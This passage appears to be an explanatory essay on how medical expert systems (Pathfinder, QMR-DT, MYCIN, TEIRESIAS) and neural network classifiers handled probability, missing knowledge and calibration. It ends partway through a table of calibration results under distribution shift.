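The Pathfinder project began in 1983 at Stanford and the University of Southern California. The Stanford group first used a method inspired by Dempster-Shafer theory because the theory was popular among its members. They later realised that they could treat the numbers from their expert, the pathologist Bharat Nathwani, as probabilities, and switched the program to Bayes' theorem without telling him. After running several cases, he exclaimed, "What did you do to the program? This is fantastic!"

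Heckerman then ran a formal test, which he reported in *An Empirical Comparison of Three Inference Methods* (1988). He randomly chose 26 cases, each with a different diagnosis, from those that other pathologists had referred to Nathwani. A pathologist in training examined each biopsy and recorded the notable features. Heckerman then applied three methods to these features, using the same expert probabilities for each, to evaluate 51 possible diseases.

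The first method was simple Bayes, which assumes that features are independent given each disease. The second, odds-likelihood, multiplied the likelihood ratios for and against each disease separately, which is equivalent to MYCIN's combining formula. The results did not add up to 100%, so the program rescaled them. The third was the group's original method, which took the probability of a disease given each feature alone and combined these probabilities with the formula x + y − xy.

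Nathwani rated each method's output from 0 to 10 without knowing which method had produced it. He also gave his own probabilities for each case, using the same list of features. To measure the harm of a wrong diagnosis, he judged what risk of immediate, painless death he would accept to avoid each possible error. Heckerman expressed the results in micromorts, each a one-in-a-million chance of death, and gave common diseases more weight. He dropped two cases because Nathwani found their features confusing.

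| Method | Average rating | Cases with the best diagnosis, out of 24 | Average harm from errors, in micromorts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simple Bayes | 8.52 | 17 | 831 |
| Odds-likelihood | 7.33 | 17 | 831 |
| Original method | 0.03 | 12 | 10,587 |

The original method did badly for two reasons. It could not use evidence against a disease, because a feature that ruled the disease out simply added zero. It also counted the prior again with every feature. If a disease has a prior of 10%, ten unrelated features will each give 10%, and the formula combines them into 65%. Heckerman, one of the method's designers, called it naive and blamed their inexperience, so the result is only weak evidence about Dempster-Shafer theory when used properly. It is more worrying for MYCIN, whose team had asked experts for their final belief and combined the answers with the same formula.

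Simple Bayes and odds-likelihood were much closer. They caused the same harm, and the difference in their ratings was only weakly significant. However, Heckerman found that odds-likelihood tended to blur the distinction between the leading diseases. Suppose three diseases are equally likely at first, and each of ten observations has a probability of 0.8 under the first disease, 0.6 under the second and 0.2 under the third. Simple Bayes gives the first disease 95%, while odds-likelihood gives it 57% and the second 43%. Nathwani preferred the blurred answer in five of the 24 cases. Heckerman's explanation is that some features were not independent, which made simple Bayes overconfident, and that the blurring partly cancelled this error.

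None of the three methods in that test represented dependence between features. *An Evaluation of the Diagnostic Accuracy of Pathfinder* (Heckerman and Nathwani, 1991) compared simple Bayes with a belief network that represented such dependence, using 53 referred cases and over 60 diseases. With the belief network, the average rating rose from 7.99 to 8.94, the number of cases in which the program reached the best diagnosis rose from 47 to 50, and the average harm fell from 340 micromorts to 16. Most cases involved no harm, so the drop in harm comes from a handful of patients, and it fell just short of the usual standard of statistical significance.

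The network was not much harder to build than the simple version, taking about 85 hours instead of 48. It contained 74,854 probabilities, compared with 16,620, but Nathwani had to supply only 13,736 of them because the program could calculate the rest. He valued avoiding a one-in-a-million risk of his own death (a micromort) at $20, and at that rate the better diagnoses were worth about $6,000 per patient.

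The network had a clear advantage in 12 cases. Only three of these advantages came from preventing the program from counting related features as separate evidence. Five came from Nathwani giving better numbers. For example, the simple version required him to estimate the colour of certain large cells in each disease, which meant mentally averaging over the different types of cell. The network let him first estimate which type would be present, then the colour for each type.

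In both studies, Nathwani supplied the program's knowledge, rated its answers and set the standard for the correct diagnosis, so neither study could test how often his judgment was right. They still showed that the choice of method strongly affected how well the program reproduced his judgment, which was enough to refute the claim made at the workshops.

### Converting INTERNIST-1

Pathfinder's designers could assume that each lymph node had only one disease, but a patient in general medicine may have several. If a symptom has ten possible causes, its full table needs 2^10, or 1,024, probabilities, one for each combination of present and absent causes. Findings in INTERNIST-1 had about ten possible causes on average. Its developers had spent more than 20 person-years recording 534 diseases, 4,040 findings and 40,740 links between them.

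Shwe, Middleton and colleagues (1991), in *Probabilistic Diagnosis Using a Reformulation of the INTERNIST-1/QMR Knowledge Base*, converted this material into a belief network called QMR-DT. (QMR, or Quick Medical Reference, was INTERNIST-1's successor.) They avoided the huge tables by assuming that each disease produces a finding through its own separate mechanism. The finding is then absent only if every mechanism fails. If one disease produces a fever in 80% of patients and another in 50%, a patient with both has a fever with probability

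1 − (0.2 × 0.5) = 0.9

Under this "noisy-OR" assumption, a finding with k possible causes needs only k numbers instead of 2^k. The assumption is less accurate when two diseases work through the same mechanism, as when both cause muscle weakness by raising blood calcium.

Most of the probabilities came from INTERNIST-1's scores, on a scale of 1 to 5, for how often a disease produces a finding. Randolph Miller, one of INTERNIST-1's main developers, helped convert these scores into probabilities from 0.025 to 0.985. The priors came from records of about 192,000 patients discharged from American hospitals in 1984.

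Shwe and colleagues also gave every finding a "leak" probability, the chance that it appears when none of the listed diseases is present. Without leaks, a single false laboratory result could reduce the probability of the correct diagnosis to zero. They calculated the leaks from INTERNIST-1's scores for how important it is to explain each finding, after a physician on the team had estimated probabilities for a sample of 44 findings.

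In the second part of the study, Middleton, Shwe and colleagues (1991) compared QMR-DT with QMR on 23 teaching cases from *Scientific American Medicine*, each describing a patient with one disease. They also tested a version of QMR-DT that assumed only one disease was present.

| Rank of the correct diagnosis | QMR | QMR-DT | One-disease version |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 11 | 12 | 13 |
| Top five | 21 | 18 | 20 |
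| Top twenty | 22 | 20 | 23 |

The differences between QMR-DT and the other two were not statistically significant. The conversion showed that a very large medical program could run on probabilities, but not that this improved its diagnoses. Exact calculation was impractical, so QMR-DT estimated the probabilities from 40,000 random trials per case. This took an average of 94 minutes on a Macintosh, compared with 3 seconds for the one-disease version.

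The network's advantage was clearer in patients with several diseases. Heckerman and Shwe also ran the noisy-OR network on their 20 difficult cases, along with a model that used the equivalent of MYCIN's combining formula. For the patient with four disorders, in whom simple Bayes had found no disease more likely than not, the MYCIN-like model gave probabilities above 50% to 43 of the 50 diseases the network ranked highest, because it did not lower one disease's probability when another explained the same findings. The network put five above 50%. Overall, the network's answers agreed best with the true diagnoses, but in three cases it ranked the patient's actual disease 74th, 116th and 212th.

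### Certainty factors inside belief networks

In *Certainty-factor-like structures in Bayesian belief networks* (2001), the computer scientist Peter Lucas argued that researchers had dismissed certainty factors too quickly. If two diseases produce a finding with probabilities x and y, the noisy-OR assumption gives

1 − (1 − x)(1 − y) = x + y − xy

MYCIN used a formula to combine two rules that support the same conclusion. Lucas concluded that designers of belief networks had reinvented this part of the certainty-factor model.

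The belief network QMR-DT uses the same formula as MYCIN, and for a similar reason: experts cannot supply a separate number for every combination of causes. MYCIN used the formula to work out how strongly several findings supported a disease. QMR-DT instead uses it to work out how likely several diseases are to produce a finding, then applies Bayes' theorem to reason back to the diseases. This lets QMR-DT lower the probability of one disease when another explains the symptoms, which MYCIN could not do. Neither group invented the formula, which goes back to Bernoulli.

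### Missing diseases and wrong probabilities

A belief network can assign probability only to possibilities its designer included. Pathfinder's developers assumed that their list of more than 60 diseases was complete, which was reasonable for diseases of the lymph node. Disease lists for general medicine were much less complete. Middleton and colleagues started with 62 teaching cases and rejected 21 because the main diagnosis was missing from QMR or INTERNIST-1. De Dombal's team in Leeds had instead kept patients whose disease was not on their program's list and counted them as failures of the program.

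The leak probabilities helped a little by allowing QMR-DT to leave a finding unexplained. Because the probabilities of its diseases did not have to add up to 100%, the program could in principle rate them all as unlikely, which a doctor might take as a hint that the patient had something else. But Middleton and colleagues could not test whether it did so, because they had excluded the patients who would have shown it. The leak probabilities were also calculated as if the program already contained every important disease, although its developers had entered 534 of the roughly 750 they expected to need.

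Wellman and colleagues describe a related problem with any fixed network. The chance that an aircraft will be ready on time may depend on spare parts, the maintenance crew's other work and the time until departure, and a designer cannot list every such situation in advance. They proposed storing general knowledge separately and having a program build a new network for each problem. A system built this way is more flexible, but it can still use only the concepts that someone has stored.

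The probabilities could also be wrong. Rounded hospital statistics listed 3,000 patients with primary aldosteronism, a hormone disorder, and 3,000 women with it. QMR-DT's developers subtracted one figure from the other and gave men a prior of zero. They noticed the error only because the test cases included a man known to have the disease. The program gave him a probability of zero for it, and no evidence could have raised that, because Bayes' theorem multiplies by the prior.

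Nathwani made a similar mistake, based on experience instead of statistics. He had told Pathfinder's developers that a certain cluster of cells never occurs in most lymph-node diseases, but while testing the program he saw small numbers of these clusters where he did not expect them. He watched for them in his daily work for the next year before giving new probabilities. In the two cases that Heckerman dropped from the 1988 comparison, simple Bayes and odds-likelihood had both given every disease on the list a probability of zero.

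## How expert systems handled questions beyond their knowledge

A program can calculate probabilities correctly and still answer a question it should have declined. Its knowledge boundary is the line between the questions it can answer reliably and those it cannot. Early systems reached this boundary whenever a search of their stored facts and rules found nothing, and their designers had to decide whether the program should then answer "no" or "I don't know". "No" is correct if the stored knowledge is complete, but it can be a serious mistake if something is missing.

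### "Unknown" and "unrecognized response" in MYCIN

A doctor who couldn't answer one of MYCIN's questions could type "UNK", for "unknown", and the consultation continued without that fact. The program also treated a fact as unknown if its rules had not established a value for it with a certainty factor above 0.2.

Some of MYCIN's rules applied when the program had not established a particular fact. One covered Gram-negative, rod-shaped organisms that can live with or without oxygen. If MYCIN had not established which broad category such an organism belonged to, the rule gave *Pseudomonas* a certainty factor of 0.3. This was a reasonable fallback when the laboratory results were poor, but the rule also applied when the category was unknown because MYCIN lacked a rule for working it out.

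In *Interactive Transfer of Expertise*, Davis (1979) deliberately caused this failure by deleting a rule from MYCIN. Without it, MYCIN could not work out that an organism belonged to the Enterobacteriaceae. MYCIN treated this gap in its rules as if it were a fact about the patient, so the fallback rule ran and wrongly added *Pseudomonas* to the list of likely causes.

If a doctor typed a word not in MYCIN's vocabulary, the program printed "unrecognized response". *Some Expert Systems Need Common Sense* (McCarthy, 1984) reports that it did this for new bacteria, such as the one that causes Legionnaires' disease, which doctors came to understand only after MYCIN was finished. *Expert Systems and Common Sense* (McCarthy, 1986) reports that it gave the same reply when told that the patient was dead.

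The message at least stopped MYCIN from drawing conclusions from a word it could not interpret, but it appeared only if the doctor typed such a word. If a doctor did not suspect Legionnaires' disease and entered only symptoms and test results that MYCIN could interpret, the program would show no message and would look for the cause among the organisms already in its knowledge base.

### The closed-world assumption

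An airline timetable lists the flights that exist, so a traveller who finds no direct Air Canada flight from Vancouver to New York concludes that there isn't one. The computer scientist Raymond Reiter named the rule behind this conclusion the closed-world assumption. A program that follows it treats any statement it cannot derive from its stored facts as false. Under the alternative, the open-world assumption, a program treats a statement it can neither prove nor disprove as unknown.

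The closed-world assumption greatly reduces the number of facts that someone has to enter. Suppose an airline serves 50 cities and has 200 direct routes, counting each direction separately. There are 50 × 49 = 2,450 possible routes, so without the assumption someone would have to enter 2,250 more facts, one for each route the airline does not fly. Reiter (1977), in *On Closed World Data Bases*, gives an example with four teachers, two of whom teach a certain student. If someone asks which teachers do not teach the student, ordinary logic yields no names, because the database contains no record that the other two don't.

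Reiter stressed that the closed-world assumption requires complete knowledge of the subject. If nobody has checked whether Air Canada flies directly from Vancouver to Chicago, the database has no entry for the route, and the program answers "no" when it should answer "unknown". The same mistake can be dangerous in a hospital, where a patient's record may list no penicillin allergy either because the patient has none or because nobody asked.

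Partial knowledge can even produce a contradiction. Suppose a database records only that a flight stops in Toronto or Montreal. The program cannot prove that the flight stops in Toronto, so it concludes that the flight does not stop there. It reaches the same conclusion about Montreal, and the two conclusions together contradict the record. Reiter proved that this cannot happen in a consistent database with no statements that join positive facts with "or", such as "Toronto or Montreal". However, such a database cannot record what is known about the flight.

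*Negation as Failure* (Clark, 1978) described a similar rule for programs that answer questions by searching for proofs. If every possible proof of a statement fails, the program may conclude that the statement is false. The programming language Prolog handles "not" this way. Clark showed that these conclusions are justified if one reads the stored rules as complete definitions. For example, suppose one rule lets passengers with a ticket board a plane and another lets airline staff board. If the two rules are a complete definition of who may board, they also imply that nobody else may.

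The program must finish searching for a proof before it can conclude anything from not finding one. This is easy with a small timetable. But Reiter pointed out in *On Reasoning by Default* that for some bodies of knowledge, including ordinary arithmetic, no general method can always establish that a statement has no proof. A program may then search forever without having grounds to answer "no".

### Assumptions that a program can take back

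Reiter treated the closed-world assumption as one case of assuming something in the absence of information to the contrary. One travel program, for example, set a customer's home town to Palo Alto unless it could infer a different one.

Default assumptions are useful because most general statements have exceptions. Birds fly, but penguins, ostriches and fledglings do not. If a program's rule is that a bird flies when it is not a penguin, not an ostrich and so on, the program must prove each of these conditions before it can conclude that a bird called Tweety flies. It cannot do so if its only information is that Tweety is a bird. With a default rule, it concludes that Tweety flies unless it can prove that an exception applies.

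In everyday reasoning, a new fact can overturn an old conclusion, which never happens in ordinary logic. Researchers call such reasoning nonmonotonic. McCarthy gives an example in *Common Sense Reasoning*, a section of his 1984 lecture. If you know that McCarthy has a car, you may decide to ask him for a ride. You change your mind when you hear that the car is being repaired, and change it back when you learn that it will be ready in half an hour. Each new fact reverses your conclusion, even though it is consistent with what you knew before.

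A program that reasons from default assumptions has to keep track of which conclusions depend on which assumptions. Suppose it assumes that a traveller is starting from Palo Alto, plans the whole trip, and is then told that the traveller is starting from Los Angeles. It should change the first leg, and perhaps the last, but keep the rest. Reiter proposed storing each conclusion with the default assumptions behind it, so that the program could find and delete the conclusions that depended on a false assumption.

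Such rules can also interfere with each other. For example, a program might have one rule to assume that Ann is on duty if it cannot show that Bob is, and another to assume that Bob is on duty if it cannot show that Ann is. Its answer then depends on which rule it applies first. Reiter considered this clearly unacceptable, but in 1978 he had no general theory that ruled it out.

A default also hides the program's ignorance from the user. "Palo Alto" looks the same in an itinerary whether the traveller supplied it or the program assumed it. Reiter's records contain enough information to distinguish the two, but a designer has to decide to show it.

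McCarthy's lecture also suggests when it is safe to draw a conclusion from what someone leaves unsaid. Suppose a customer orders a birdcage and gets one without a top. A judge would let the customer refuse to pay, because the bird might fly away. But if the builder includes a top, a customer who never mentioned that the bird is a penguin can't demand a discount because the top wasn't needed. People expect to be told if a bird can't fly and it matters, so the builder may assume that it can unless told otherwise. An airline has a similar reason to list all its flights. Most collections of facts come with no understanding that everything relevant has been included.

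### "If it were true, I would know"

SCHOLAR, a teaching program developed in the early 1970s at the research company Bolt Beranek and Newman, discussed the geography of South America with students in typed English. Its designers, Jaime Carbonell and Allan Collins, wanted it to distinguish "no" from "I don't know" as a human tutor does.

Carbonell and Collins (1974) contrasted a catalogue of moon rocks with a general store of geographical facts. If the catalogue contains no basalt, the program can answer that the astronauts brought none back. If the geography program has no volcanoes stored for the United States, it should say that it doesn't know whether there are any. SCHOLAR therefore distinguished complete lists from incomplete ones. A program can sensibly count the states on the Pacific coast from a stored list, but not the cities, because its list of cities is probably incomplete.

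When a list was incomplete, SCHOLAR first looked for a contradiction. For example, if soil was stored as barren, the program answered "no" when asked whether it was fertile. If it found no contradiction, it could try what Carbonell and Collins called the lack-of-knowledge inference, which treated a statement as probably false because the program would have had it stored if it were true.

How strongly a missing record suggests that something is false depends on how much the program knows about the subject and how important the fact would be. Every fact in SCHOLAR had an importance tag, from 0 for the most important to 6 for the least. If the program has stored many minor details about Peru but has no record of something that would be among the most important facts about the country, that thing probably isn't true. If it has stored only Peru's capital and location, the missing record is weak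 evidence.

In *Fragments of a Theory of Human Plausible Reasoning*, Collins based his rules of inference on about 60 answers that four people gave to everyday questions. In one example, someone reasons that Henry Kissinger, the American diplomat, can't be 6 feet 6 inches tall, because they would have heard about it. The inference is stronger if the person is famous, the property is unusual, or the reasoner knows a lot about the person's appearance. It would be weaker for an obscure senator, or if Kissinger were a basketball player, because then nobody would find his height worth mentioning.

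One person Collins questioned thought the Nile was longer than the Mekong because a book on rivers he had read in junior high school included the Nile and the Amazon but not the Mekong. He then became less sure, and said the omission could reflect "just an American view". He had realized that the book might have left out the Mekong because it was far from the United States, regardless of its length. His doubt was justified because, although the Nile is longer, the Mekong is one of the fifteen or so longest rivers in the world.

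By Bayes' theorem, how much the Mekong's absence from the book counts against its being one of the world's longest rivers depends on how complete the book is. Suppose the chance that it is one of them is 50% before the student opens the book. If the book includes 95% of such rivers and no others, the Mekong's absence has a likelihood ratio of 0.05 and lowers the chance to about 5%. If the book includes only 10% of them, the ratio is 0.9 and the chance falls only to 47%. The closed-world assumption is equivalent to assuming that the book includes all of them.

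Gentner and Collins (1981), in *Studies of inference from lack of knowledge*, tested whether people reason this way. They asked 14 students to rate how likely various events were, on a scale from −5 (certainly not) to 5 (certainly). In one story, someone has seen an oriole and a starling, and the question is whether that person has ever seen a robin. In another version, the person is the reader's niece, who doesn't remember seeing a robin. The average ratings across ten such stories were:

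| | Memorable event, such as seeing a robin | Less memorable event, such as seeing a wren |
|---|---|---|
| No information about the person's memory | 2.39 | 0.12 |
| The person does not remember it | −0.97 | −0.59 |

Forgetting counted as evidence against both kinds of event, and counted for much more when the event was memorable. It also counted for more when the story described the person as knowing a lot about the subject (an average rating of −1.46) than when it described a novice (−0.10).

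The experiment shows how the students interpreted a gap in memory, but not whether they were right or how people judge their own expertise. Gentner and Collins suspected that people judge it by how many similar facts come to mind, but a second experiment ruled this out. A designer who wanted a program to judge the depth of its own knowledge therefore had no established human method to copy.

### How TEIRESIAS checked new rules

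Davis had deleted the MYCIN rule to demonstrate TEIRESIAS, a program he wrote to help medical experts find and correct errors in MYCIN's rules without a programmer.

TEIRESIAS first traced the wrong diagnosis back through the rules that had produced it. It showed the expert each rule and asked whether it was correct and should have applied to this patient. The questions led to the conclusion that MYCIN needed a new rule to identify the organism as one of the Enterobacteriaceae. Davis, playing the expert, typed in a rule that gave this identification a certainty factor of 0.8 if the patient had a certain type of blood infection and the sample came from a normally sterile part of the body.

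The program then compared the new rule with a summary of the existing rules on the same topic. TEIRESIAS built these summaries itself by recording which conditions appeared often and which tended to appear together. Existing rules that mentioned the infection and the site of the sample usually also mentioned how the organism had entered the body, but the new rule did not. TEIRESIAS reported the omission and suggested adding a condition that the organism had entered through the digestive tract, as it had in this patient. Davis accepted this suggestion but rejected a second one, that the rule should also draw a conclusion about the organism's exact identity.

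When MYCIN ran the case again, *Pseudomonas* disappeared from the list and two organisms that had been missing appeared. The error had been planted for the demonstration, so the result does not show how often TEIRESIAS would help with real errors. TEIRESIAS could judge only whether a new rule resembled the old ones. Davis warned that this would mislead if the old rules were wrong or were a poor guide to later ones.

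The summaries also showed roughly where MYCIN lacked knowledge. TEIRESIAS ranked them by the number and strength of the rules behind each, and an expert could ask where MYCIN needed more rules. In one example, TEIRESIAS reported that MYCIN had only two rules for concluding that an infection might be infective endocarditis, an infection of the heart's lining or valves, and prompted the expert for another.

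Davis called this rule count a very primitive measure, because three or four rules may be all there is to know about one subject while a hundred are too few for another. A better measure would compare the program's knowledge with all there is to know about the subject, but the program does not contain that information. Some items, such as a patient's name, need no rules because no rule could deduce them. TEIRESIAS also needed at least two rules to build a summary, so a disease with no rules would never have appeared on its list of weak topics. Davis saw "no easy ways" to detect missing knowledge using only the knowledge already stored.

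### Tetracycline for cholera

McCarthy's best-known example of MYCIN's limits involves an organism in the program's vocabulary. If a doctor reported cholera bacteria in a patient's intestines, MYCIN recommended two weeks of the antibiotic tetracycline and nothing else. McCarthy wrote that the drug would presumably kill the bacteria, but the patient would most likely die of cholera long before that. Cholera kills through fluid loss from severe diarrhoea, so the urgent treatment is to replace the fluid.

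MYCIN could not take this into account. It stored information about bacteria, symptoms, tests, sites of infection and antibiotics, but nothing about death, and its rules went directly from findings to a treatment. In *Common Sense Knowledge*, another section of the lecture, McCarthy notes that MYCIN did not predict what would happen to the patient. It therefore could not infer that the patient would keep losing fluid while the antibiotic took effect.

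McCarthy added that a physician would presumably know that the diarrhoea needed treatment and would look elsewhere for how to treat it, which makes the example less damaging than it first appears. MYCIN's job was to choose antibiotics, and its developers had designed it for blood infections and meningitis. Its failure was to answer a question about an intestinal infection as usual, without warning that the answer was incomplete.

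Better certainty factors would not have helped, because MYCIN could have correctly assigned high certainty to every conclusion it scored. The laboratory may have identified the organism beyond doubt, and tetracycline may well be a suitable drug.

### Brittleness and the Cyc project

McCarthy called expert systems "brittle", meaning that they were hard to extend beyond the field their designers had planned for and usually did not recognise their own limits. Douglas Lenat and Edward Feigenbaum, a co-creator of DENDRAL, made brittleness a central theme of *On the Thresholds of Knowledge* (1987). They described expert systems as performing very well within their specialty but failing abruptly at its edge. A human expert's performance declines more gradually, because people can fall back on general knowledge or an analogy with something familiar. Lenat often gave the example of a medical program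 that might diagnose measles when given a description of a rusty old car.

They proposed to remedy this by giving programs the general knowledge that people take for granted. Lenat had begun this work in 1984 with Cyc, a project at a research consortium in Austin, Texas. His staff wrote everyday facts by hand in a formal language. The plan was to do this for about a decade, after which Cyc would know enough to learn much of the rest by reading.

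By the late 2010s, Cyc contained more than 20 million facts and rules. The company that took over the project in the 1990s found some customers, including the Cleveland Clinic, which used Cyc to help researchers search patient records. But Cyc never became able to learn mainly by reading, and it did not become the foundation that Lenat had hoped other expert systems would share.

General knowledge would help with the rusty car, because a program that contains the facts that measles affects people and that a car is not a person can reject the question. It would also help with cholera, if the program could work out that a patient may die before a drug takes effect. It is less useful for a disease discovered after the program was finished, since common sense would not show that the list of diseases was out of date. Adding facts to Cyc let it handle more questions, but its developers still faced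 Davis's problem of detecting what was missing.

### Relying on the doctor

Most developers of expert systems kept the program's field narrow, documented what it could not do, and expected a competent user to notice when a case did not fit. McCarthy thought that MYCIN did reasonably well without common sense under these conditions. When a member of his audience argued that a patient is safe only if at least two of the program, the physician and the patient have common sense, he replied that with MYCIN the physician was supposed to supply it, but he was not sure whether the program needed it too.

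Specialists disagreed about whether MYCIN was ready for general use by doctors. McCarthy asked several of them whether it would be appropriate to sell the program on cassettes to doctors with small computers. Some said yes, if there were a way to keep it up to date with new tests, diagnoses and antibiotics. Others said it was not close to being usable outside experiments, because it did not know its own limitations. McCarthy suspected that the second group had partly absorbed a common belief among programmers that users are idiots.

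There is almost no evidence of how MYCIN handled cases beyond its knowledge, because doctors never used it routinely. The organisers of Yu's trial chose only meningitis cases, so the trial could not show how MYCIN would respond to an unsuitable case or what doctors would do with its advice. Researchers now test how language models respond to unsuitable questions by asking them deliberately unanswerable ones.

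The programs for abdominal pain were used much more, but the evidence from them is indirect. In the Leeds study by Wilson and colleagues, the researchers screened out unsuitable patients themselves. In the trial across eight British hospitals, doctors skipped the computer when a case looked obvious, not when a patient fell outside the program's limits. Neither study shows that ordinary users would have respected those limits without supervision. Companies also hoped that expert systems would advise inexperienced staff, who would be the least likely to notice that a case did not fit.

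Even a careful doctor can respect a program's limit only if it is clear beforehand which cases the limit excludes. If the program should not be used for pain that has lasted more than a week, the doctor can ask the patient when the pain began. But a rule against using it for diseases that are not on its list is impossible to follow, because the doctor is consulting the program to find out which disease the patient has.

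## Confidence in neural networks before large language models

A neural network learns from labelled examples instead of rules or probabilities supplied by an expert. To build one that tells cats from dogs, a developer collects thousands of photographs, each with the right label. The network computes a score for each label from the pixels, using many adjustable numbers called weights. Training gradually changes the weights to raise the probability the network assigns to the right labels.

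Training neural networks to output probabilities removed some of MYCIN's difficulties. Nobody had to ask a specialist what 0.7 meant, and anyone with labelled examples could check the network's probabilities against frequencies. The usual training penalty, the negative logarithm of the probability given to the right label, is a proper scoring rule, so with unlimited data the network with the lowest possible penalty would be perfectly calibrated. But training data are limited, and people still choose the list of labels.

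### Softmax and the fixed list

The last step in most classifiers is a formula called softmax, which turns the scores z into probabilities:

probability of class k = exp(z_k) / (exp(z_1) + exp(z_2) + … + exp(z_n))

If a photograph scores 5 for "cat" and 2 for "dog", the exponentials are about 148.4 and 7.4, so "cat" gets 95% and "dog" gets 5%. The probabilities always add up to 100% over the listed classes.

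Softmax's output depends only on the gap between the scores. Scores of −5 and −8 also give 95% and 5%, so even if low scores for both animals were a sign that the picture showed neither, softmax would discard it. In effect, softmax applies the closed-world assumption to the list of classes. *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions* (Li, Lu and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a cat-dog classifier shown a picture of an airplane. If the airplane has some feature that separated cats from dogs in training, the network may confidently call it a cat. An even split would be a better answer, but the network was not trained to produce one for airplanes, because its training data contained none.

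### When to decline

A program can use its probabilities to decide when not to answer. C. K. Chow gave the best rule for this in *On optimum recognition error and reject tradeoff* (1970). Suppose the most probable label has probability p of being right, a wrong answer costs E, and declining costs R. Answering then has an expected cost of (1 − p) × E, so the program should answer only if

p > 1 − R/E

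If a wrong diagnosis is ten times as bad as referring the patient to a doctor, the program should answer only when it is more than 90% sure. For any given error rate, a program that follows this rule refers the fewest patients.

Chow's rule depends on correct probabilities. If answers given a 95% probability are right only 80% of the time, the program will answer many questions it should have declined. *Multiple Reject Thresholds* showed that the rule is no longer the best when the probabilities contain errors, and proposed a separate threshold for each class.

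Chow also assumed that every case belongs to a listed class. If a classifier gives an airplane a 95% probability of being a cat, a 90% threshold will not reject it. Bishop (1994), in *Novelty Detection and Neural Network Validation*, argued that such novel inputs were an important source of error. Companies hesitated to use neural networks because it was hard to show that a network would stay reliable in routine use. Bishop proposed estimating how densely the training examples covered each region of possible inputs, and distrusting the network's output where they were sparse. He tested this on a system that monitored the flow of oil in pipelines.

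Roberts and Tarassenko (1994), in *A Probabilistic Resource Allocating Network for Novelty Detection*, built a similar model of "normal" medical signals and used it to detect epileptic seizures. These methods could flag abnormal inputs without any examples of them. They could also tell a blurred picture that might be a cat or a dog from a sharp picture of something else. Both are reasons to decline to classify an input, but a softmax probability does not distinguish between them.

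### Overconfidence and temperature scaling

In 2005 researchers found that neural networks were usually well calibrated on yes-or-no tasks. Guo, Pleiss and colleagues (2017) found in *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks* that this was no longer true of the much larger networks then in use. They trained networks to classify images and documents, and measured the expected calibration error. To calculate it, they grouped answers by confidence, took the gap between average confidence and accuracy in each group, and averaged the gaps, giving more weight to larger groups.

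| Network | Task | Error before repair | Error after temperature scaling |
|---|---|---|---|
| LeNet, 5 layers | 100 classes of small images (CIFAR-100) | 4.85% | 2.02% |
| ResNet, 110 layers | The same images | 16.53% | 1.26% |
| ResNet, 50 layers | 200 bird species | 9.19% | 1.85% |
| ResNet, 152 layers | 1,000 classes of photographs (ImageNet) | 5.48% | 1.86% |
| Averaging network, 3 layers | 20 topics of news articles | 8.02% | 4.11% |

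The 110-layer network was more accurate than the 5-layer one, but its confidence had risen more than its accuracy. Guo and colleagues suggest that once a large network classifies nearly all its training examples correctly, it can still reduce the training penalty by becoming more confident about them. In one network, the error rate on new images fell from 29% to 27% while its probability estimates got worse, so developers who cared mainly about accuracy had no reason to stop training earlier.

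The repair, temperature scaling, divides every score by the same number T before the softmax. The developer chooses T after training, using labelled examples held out for the purpose. Suppose that on every held-out photograph the cat-dog network's two scores are 3 apart, as 5 and 2 are, so that it is always 95% confident, but it is right on only 80%. A probability of 80% means odds of 4 to 1, which requires a gap of ln 4, or about 1.39. The right temperature is therefore

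T = 3 / 1.39 ≈ 2.16

The scores of 5 and 2 become about 2.31 and 0.92, and softmax now gives "cat" 80%. With the 90% threshold, the program would no longer answer. For a photograph whose two scores differ by 6, the top probability drops from 99.8% to 94%. The gap varies across real held-out examples, so the developer chooses the T that gives the lowest average penalty over all the examples.

Dividing by T never changes which label ranks highest, so accuracy stays the same, and finding T takes a fraction of a second. More flexible methods often did worse. One that fitted thousands of numbers instead of one raised the 110-layer network's calibration error from 16.53% to 25.49% because it overfitted the held-out examples.

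Guo and colleagues assumed that the held-out examples came from the same source as the cases the network would later be used on. If a picture of an airplane produces a gap of 6, the network still assigns a 94% probability to "cat" after temperature scaling.

### Confidence far from the training data

Most image classifiers of the time used units called ReLUs, which output their input if it is positive and zero otherwise. Hein, Andriushchenko and Bitterwolf proved in *Why ReLU networks yield high-confidence predictions far away from the training data* (2018) that such networks assign almost 100% confidence to their answers on sufficiently extreme inputs.

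The units divide the possible inputs into a finite number of regions, and within each region every score changes linearly. If all the numbers in an input are multiplied by an ever larger factor, the input eventually enters a region that it never leaves. From there, except in rare cases, the gap between the top two scores keeps growing and the top probability approaches 100%. Temperature scaling can't prevent this, because the gap still grows without limit after it is divided by 2.16. In an older design, the radial basis function network, the scores instead depend on how close an input is to the training examples. As the input moves away from all of them, the scores fade and the classes become equally probable.

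The theorem does not directly cover photographs, because pixels have a maximum brightness. Hein and colleagues therefore also tested real images, training a network on CIFAR-10, a collection of small pictures of ten kinds of animals and vehicles, and showing it pictures of other things. They then trained another network to give all ten classes equal probability on random noise, including noise altered to make the network as confident as possible.

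| Pictures shown | Average confidence, ordinary training | Average confidence, training with noise |
|---|---|---|
| New pictures of the ten classes | 94.9% | 94.8% |
| House numbers | 80.0% | 26.3% |
| Random noise | 82.5% | 10.0% |
| Classrooms | 73.8% | 74.5% |
| Objects and animals from CIFAR-100 | 76.4% | 76.4% |

The extra training worked very well on noise and house numbers without reducing accuracy. It had almost no effect on classrooms or the CIFAR-100 pictures, which look more like the training photographs. Users are also more likely to encounter mistakes on images like these, since few people will ask a classifier to identify random noise.

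### Distribution shift

A network can also be given unfamiliar pictures of familiar things. Researchers use the term distribution shift for a difference between the cases used to build a system and the cases it handles in use. The Leeds program for abdominal pain underwent such a shift when it moved to other hospitals. *Can You Trust Your Model's Uncertainty?* (Ovadia, Nado and colleagues, 2019) measured the effect of shift on image classifiers by distorting images in 16 ways, such as blurring, at five levels of intensity.

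Researchers compared temperature scaling with methods that average over many possible networks. A Bayesian neural network (unrelated to belief networks, despite the name) has a probability distribution over its weights instead of a single value for each. It averages the predictions from many sets of weights drawn from that distribution. An ensemble is simpler: a developer trains several networks from different random starting points and averages their probabilities. If one network gives "cat" 95% and "dog" 5%, and another gives the reverse, the average is 50% for each. The disagreement shows that the training data did not determine the answer. This is the second kind of ignorance described at the start, uncertainty about the probability itself.

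Over the 80 distorted versions of each collection, the calibration errors were:

| Method | CIFAR-10, median | CIFAR-10, worst quarter above | ImageNet, median | ImageNet, worst quarter above |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No repair | 12.7% | 28.8% | 10.2% | 16.4% |
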